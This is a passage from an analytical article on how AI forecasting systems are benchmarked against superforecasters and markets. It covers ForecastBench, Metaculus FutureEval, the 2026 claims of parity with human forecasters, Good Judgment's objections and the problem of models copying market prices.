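- **The uncertainty.** Give the interval and the detection limit, especially when the result is not significant. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend showing the result with each period left out in turn.
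- **The questions.** Explain who or what wrote them, and whether a model reworded them.

For the invented target model above, the report might read: "The Brier score before the cutoff was 0.13. We estimate that leakage improved it by 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07), which gives a corrected score of 0.17. The test would reliably detect leakage of 0.04 or more."

When a method has measured only a jump at the cutoff, Zhang and Stadie advise testers to report the jump separately and leave the original score unadjusted. If there is time, they recommend collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, so that no correction for memorized outcomes is needed.

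## Live benchmarks that wait for the outcome

Scores from live benchmarks don't need the corrections for leakage that backtest scores do, but they still need interpreting. In 2026, most of the arguments about them were about the human forecasts and market prices that testers use for comparison.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which software creates by filling templates with figures from public sources. Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, according to Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and are taken from Polymarket and three forecasting platforms.

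Each round has five steps:

1. Ten days before forecasts are due, the testers fix the list of questions and record the current market price or crowd forecast for each market question.
2. By the deadline, each system submits one probability for every market question and up to eight for every dataset question, covering different resolution dates.
3. Software looks for new outcomes every night and updates the scores.
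4. Once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about 10 days, a new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.
5. After 50 days, the system joins the main leaderboard, which gives dataset and market questions equal weight.

The main leaderboard allows search tools, extra training, combinations of several models and access to the prices recorded in the first step. A separate leaderboard ranks models without access to tools or prices.

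### Comparing answers to different questions

To compare systems that joined in different months, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. In this invented example, both events happen:

| Question | Forecast | Market price | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Difference |
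|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |

Ordinary Brier scores make the forecaster with the easy question look much better. After the adjustment, the forecaster with the hard question scores better because it improved on the market's forecast.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the testers estimate their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who took part in more than one round. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and an AI model, Maple, scored 0.13 on the same questions. In 2025, Maple scores 0.15 on new questions, while a newer model, Oak, scores 0.12. Maple's worse score suggests the new questions are 0.02 harder, so Oak would have scored about 0.10 on the old ones, matching the superforecasters.

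This works only if Maple's skill stayed the same. If the questions were equally hard and Maple did worse because its background knowledge had gone out of date, then Oak is really 0.02 worse than the superforecasters. Recency can therefore make newer models look better than they are, even without leakage. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis by a pseudonymous author, ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Their skill probably declines somewhat within that year, and it is unclear how much this affects the leaderboard.

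Dominus reports that in the institute's own simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score. Comparing models with superforecasters is especially hard, though, because the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with them, so the testers had to compare the two indirectly, through other models.

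### FutureX, Prophet Arena and FutureEval

FutureX, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities launched in 2025, mainly tests agents. Software gathers new questions from websites every day, and agents do their own research before answering. The questions range from multiple choice to open-ended, such as the highest price a share will reach on a given day. FutureX is therefore a broader test of research than ForecastBench, where forecasters only give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. But a FutureX score can depend as much on how well an agent searches as on how well it judges evidence.

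In Prophet Arena, Yang, Mahns and colleagues try to separate the two skills. They take live questions from the prediction market Kalshi and give every model the same package of news and market data, so differences in scores come mostly from how models use the information. They also calculate how much money a model would have made by betting on its forecasts. This is useful because a model can get a good Brier score by staying close to the market price, but it can make money only by disagreeing with the price and being right.

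Metaculus' *FutureEval* has the most direct comparison between people and AI of any benchmark. It has a leaderboard of models that all use the same prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting systems, or bots. Metaculus also picks a panel of professional forecasters for their records on its platform. Unlike the superforecasters on ForecastBench, they answer some of the same tournament questions as the bots, in the same season.

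### Bots against professionals

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus put 297 scored questions to 173 bots and gave 99 of those questions to ten professional forecasters (Pros). The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer within the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus then compared two teams. One combined the forecasts of all ten Pros, and the other combined those of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the bots this way prevents a bot from making the team through luck on the questions that decide the match. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

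100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
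| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The interval in the last row is implied by the published p-value of 0.935.

The bots nearly closed a large gap with the Pros in about a year. If the Pros gave 70% to the outcome that occurred, the earlier score of −20.03 would mean the bots gave it 57%, and the later score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

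The high p-value means the summer data fit a tie well, but the interval also includes a lead of several points for either team, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good. The smaller gap is not stronger evidence of a tie than the spring result, because the summer interval is wider. Wilson also found no significant change between the two seasons.

In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. A team can win most questions by being overconfident, so the 64% doesn't by itself show that the Pros were the better forecasters. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a team that says 75% will beat one that says 70% seven times out of ten, but will have a worse average score in the long run.

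Individual Pros did somewhat better than the team result suggests. In summer, four of the ten Pros scored above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The near-tie also applies only to a team of the best bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

It also doesn't apply to an ordinary model with a simple prompt. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots, which use the same short prompt with different models. One of them came second among all the bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best Metaculus bot, based on GPT-5.1, came 18th. The leading bots now gain a lot from the research and forecasting software around the model, although their developers may also have used newer models.

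Bots have done well against larger fields of people too. On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading bots, so this caution goes against his interest.

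### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. It was responding to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from earlier that month. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

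This was earlier than the institute's researchers had projected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend in model scores to November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues moved the estimate to May 2027 in early 2026, when superforecasters had a Brier Index of 70.6 and the best systems had 67.9.

The claim of parity again rests on finding no significant difference. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for them. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

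Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about unusual events, whereas dataset questions favor models that can quickly look up and process a lot of data. By August 11 the scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, according to Dominus. But the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved market questions, which count for half of their overall result, while their 521 dataset questions count for the other half.

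Comparing scores from different months can also mislead. The superforecasters' score on market questions was 80.3 in April and fell by almost five points over the next four months, even though they made no new forecasts. ForecastBench subtracts the difficulty of the questions a forecaster answered, then adds back the average difficulty of all its resolved market questions, and that average had risen by 37%. Someone who compared Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were well ahead.

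The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, but the results do not seem to have come out by early December. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, nevertheless considers it settled that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, November 19, 2026). The live results reasonably support the claim that the best specialized systems equal the best people. The evidence that they beat them is much weaker, and the FutureEval results published on December 1 don't add to it.

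### Good Judgment's case against parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but several of its objections are sound.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, written for Good Judgment, Hatch mainly complains that AI systems improve every month while the human forecasts stay fixed in July 2024. Hatch quotes the institute confirming that newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch wants a contest in which both have the same questions, starting time, information and rules, and has invited the leading AI companies to take part.

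In its announcement, the institute lists the 2024 forecasts as the first caveat and says that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. The disagreement is mostly about whether "likely reached parity" is a fair summary of such evidence. The phrase seems fair as a description of the leaderboard, but the evidence seems too weak to support a general claim about superforecasters.

Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise didn't show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that they had many questions and little time, and that each question had about eight forecasters on average. Good Judgment's own projects use at least 16, who discuss their forecasts and update them as news arrives. Good Judgment cites earlier randomized trials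 in which teams consistently beat individuals.

A better-organized panel would probably have scored higher, but the 2024 data can't show by how much. FutureEval provides some indirect evidence, because its Pros can talk to each other and revise their forecasts, and they still nearly tied with the bots. Hatch responds that Pros are not superforecasters, a title that requires a long record and, in Good Judgment's view, a particular team process. Superforecaster teams could therefore be better than the Pros, but Good Judgment has published no head-to-head test showing that they beat the current bots.

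Another objection, from Good Judgment, is that some market questions are really about data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. If many are like this, the institute's argument that market questions test judgment is weaker. Developers have also had two years to study the templates behind the dataset questions, which the superforecasters saw for the first time.

When many systems enter a leaderboard, some may rank high by luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made this point about testing many systems every two weeks. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three had dropped below them. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Luck is unlikely to explain that many, though some came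 from the same developer and so aren't independent. At that point, the preliminary leaderboard still covered only dataset questions.

### Have superforecasters kept their edge?

Good Judgment cites two newer comparisons as evidence that its forecasters still have an advantage. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and that its explanations showed it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

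This was a backtest, though with controls for the model's training cutoff. Good Judgment's best example is also a small win. In September 2025 its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, so they scored 0, compared with 0.0064 for a 92% forecast.

The other comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, is live and uses forecasts for 16 races from the day before the November election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would have widened the gap.

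The 16 races weren't independent tests. Superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, so one correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of their lead. The result shows that people can still sometimes beat a busy market, but because no AI system took part, it doesn't show that they would have beaten Cassi's system.

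### Forecasts that lean on the market price

The most serious problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters may copy the market price they are shown. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score on these questions, ahead of many newer models. Its forecasts matched the supplied price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of all its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of that price.

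Copying a public price is not leakage, because the price was available on the forecast date. Anyone who wants the most accurate probability has good reason to look at it. But a model that only copies prices is useless for questions without a market, and its score doesn't measure its own judgment. ForecastBench's early scoring rules encouraged copying. Karger and colleagues explained in a 2025 presentation that the benchmark scored open market questions against the crowd forecast until the real outcome was known.

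The institute's basic models show how much the price is worth. It runs them on the same questions with and without it, and Dominus calculated typical scores from those runs:

| What the forecaster submits | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic model's forecast, without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic model's forecast, with the price | 68.1 |
| An exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
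| Cassi's forecast | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than answering 50% every time until they saw the price. Even then, they would have scored higher by copying it. But they had no search tools, so their results are weak evidence of what a system like Cassi's could do without the price.

Dominus then tested whether anyone on ForecastBench had improved on the market. The analysis covered 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions and the 527 forecasters that had answered at least 50 of these questions. It worked in three steps:

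1. For every question, subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, then average the differences. A negative average means that the forecaster did better than the market.
2. Draw 2,000 random samples from that forecaster's questions to see how much the average could vary by chance.
3. Adjust for the number of tests, since a few of the 527 forecasters would appear to beat the market through luck alone. The adjustment limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

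After the adjustment, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Cassi's average difference was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Dominus estimates that luck alone would have produced about two such results.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before the deadline and scores them against the price on the deadline, so it isn't quite the test against the given price that Dominus describes. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions that had both. Someone who copied the price in the prompt would therefore count as worse than the market. By Dominus's figures, 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries did better than copying the older price would have, though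 nobody has tested how many of those were lucky.

The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on the main leaderboard have search tools and could look up the current price when they submit. That is a good reason to use it as a benchmark for those systems. The analysis then supports a slightly different conclusion, that no forecaster has clearly beaten the market price on the forecast date.

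Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve a more lenient test, without the adjustment for 527 attempts, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the main comparison, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, and many of the questions that put it there were probably also in Dominus's test.

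It is also hard to tell which systems are copying the market price. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions. But about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where two good forecasters would often agree closely without copying. Dominus makes no claim about how any of these systems produced their forecasts. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

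A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. If so, averaging its forecast with the price would improve on the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, tested for such information in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost none, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though their result comes from a single round.

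These results suggest that much of the accuracy on market questions comes from the markets themselves. Cassi leads the superforecasters by one point on the leaderboard, but both had a strong starting point. A cleaner test would use questions with no market, or hide the price and block searches for it.

### Types of questions that live tests rarely ask

Most live questions are about whether something will happen, but a government deciding on a policy would rather know what would happen *if* it adopted the policy. Alexander, who talked to people at the institute, reports that about a year before November 2026 it found that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The people at the institute expected that models had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. A new experiment should give a better answer within months.

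Live benchmarks have trouble with conditional questions because most of these questions never resolve. If a government doesn't adopt a policy, nobody learns what the policy would have done. The institute is therefore trying *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then score every branch, but it is uncertain how well skill in a game carries over to real policy.

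AI progress has also been hard to predict. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. He cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, that year. A single miss wouldn't discredit a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck.

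### Early answers and false pages

Even when a benchmark collects forecasts in advance, the answer may already be known. An event may happen after the testers write the question but before a system submits its forecast. Newspapers can also report a result weeks before it is officially confirmed. A system that finds such a report is using legitimate information, but it is looking up the answer rather than predicting it. This can happen on FutureX, where agents search the live web, and on ForecastBench, which collects forecasts ten days after fixing its questions.

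Some questions are nearly settled when forecasts are made. ForecastBench's round of September 28, 2025 included a question on whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by September 30. With two days left, a forecaster mainly had to check the count so far.

Metaculus keeps each question open to bots for only an hour and a half, so that they all work from nearly the same news. The timing may give bots a slight advantage over Pros who forecast up to three days earlier and didn't update.

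Live search also exposes agents to false information. FutureX found that fabricated web pages can mislead agents. This would usually lower a score, whereas leakage usually raises it. It could also change the ranking of systems if some are better at spotting fakes. People who bet on prediction markets have a financial reason to publish false reports, so a forecaster that will work on the open web should probably face this risk in testing.

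### What waiting costs

Metaculus stopped collecting spring forecasts on April 15, 2026, and Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) appeared on September 2. Nine of the ten leading bot makers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the paper appeared. Developers can get faster feedback from Metaculus's two-week tournaments, but only on questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, and its current scores provide almost no evidence of how well models forecast those events.

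Live tests also need many questions to detect small differences. The spring interval implies that the gap between bots and Pros varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. Metaculus would need roughly 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of one point. Collecting that many would take almost nine years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, and the bots would change many times in that period.

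Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season, so a bot's final score may combine the results of several models and prompts and can't be attributed to a single version. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed for the whole season, so their scores show more clearly what each model can do.

Nobody can rerun a live test exactly. A developer who wants to know whether a new search tool would have helped in March can't have the new bot search the web as it was then. If the bot answers the old questions now, the test becomes a backtest, and outcomes can leak in all the ways that live testing avoided.
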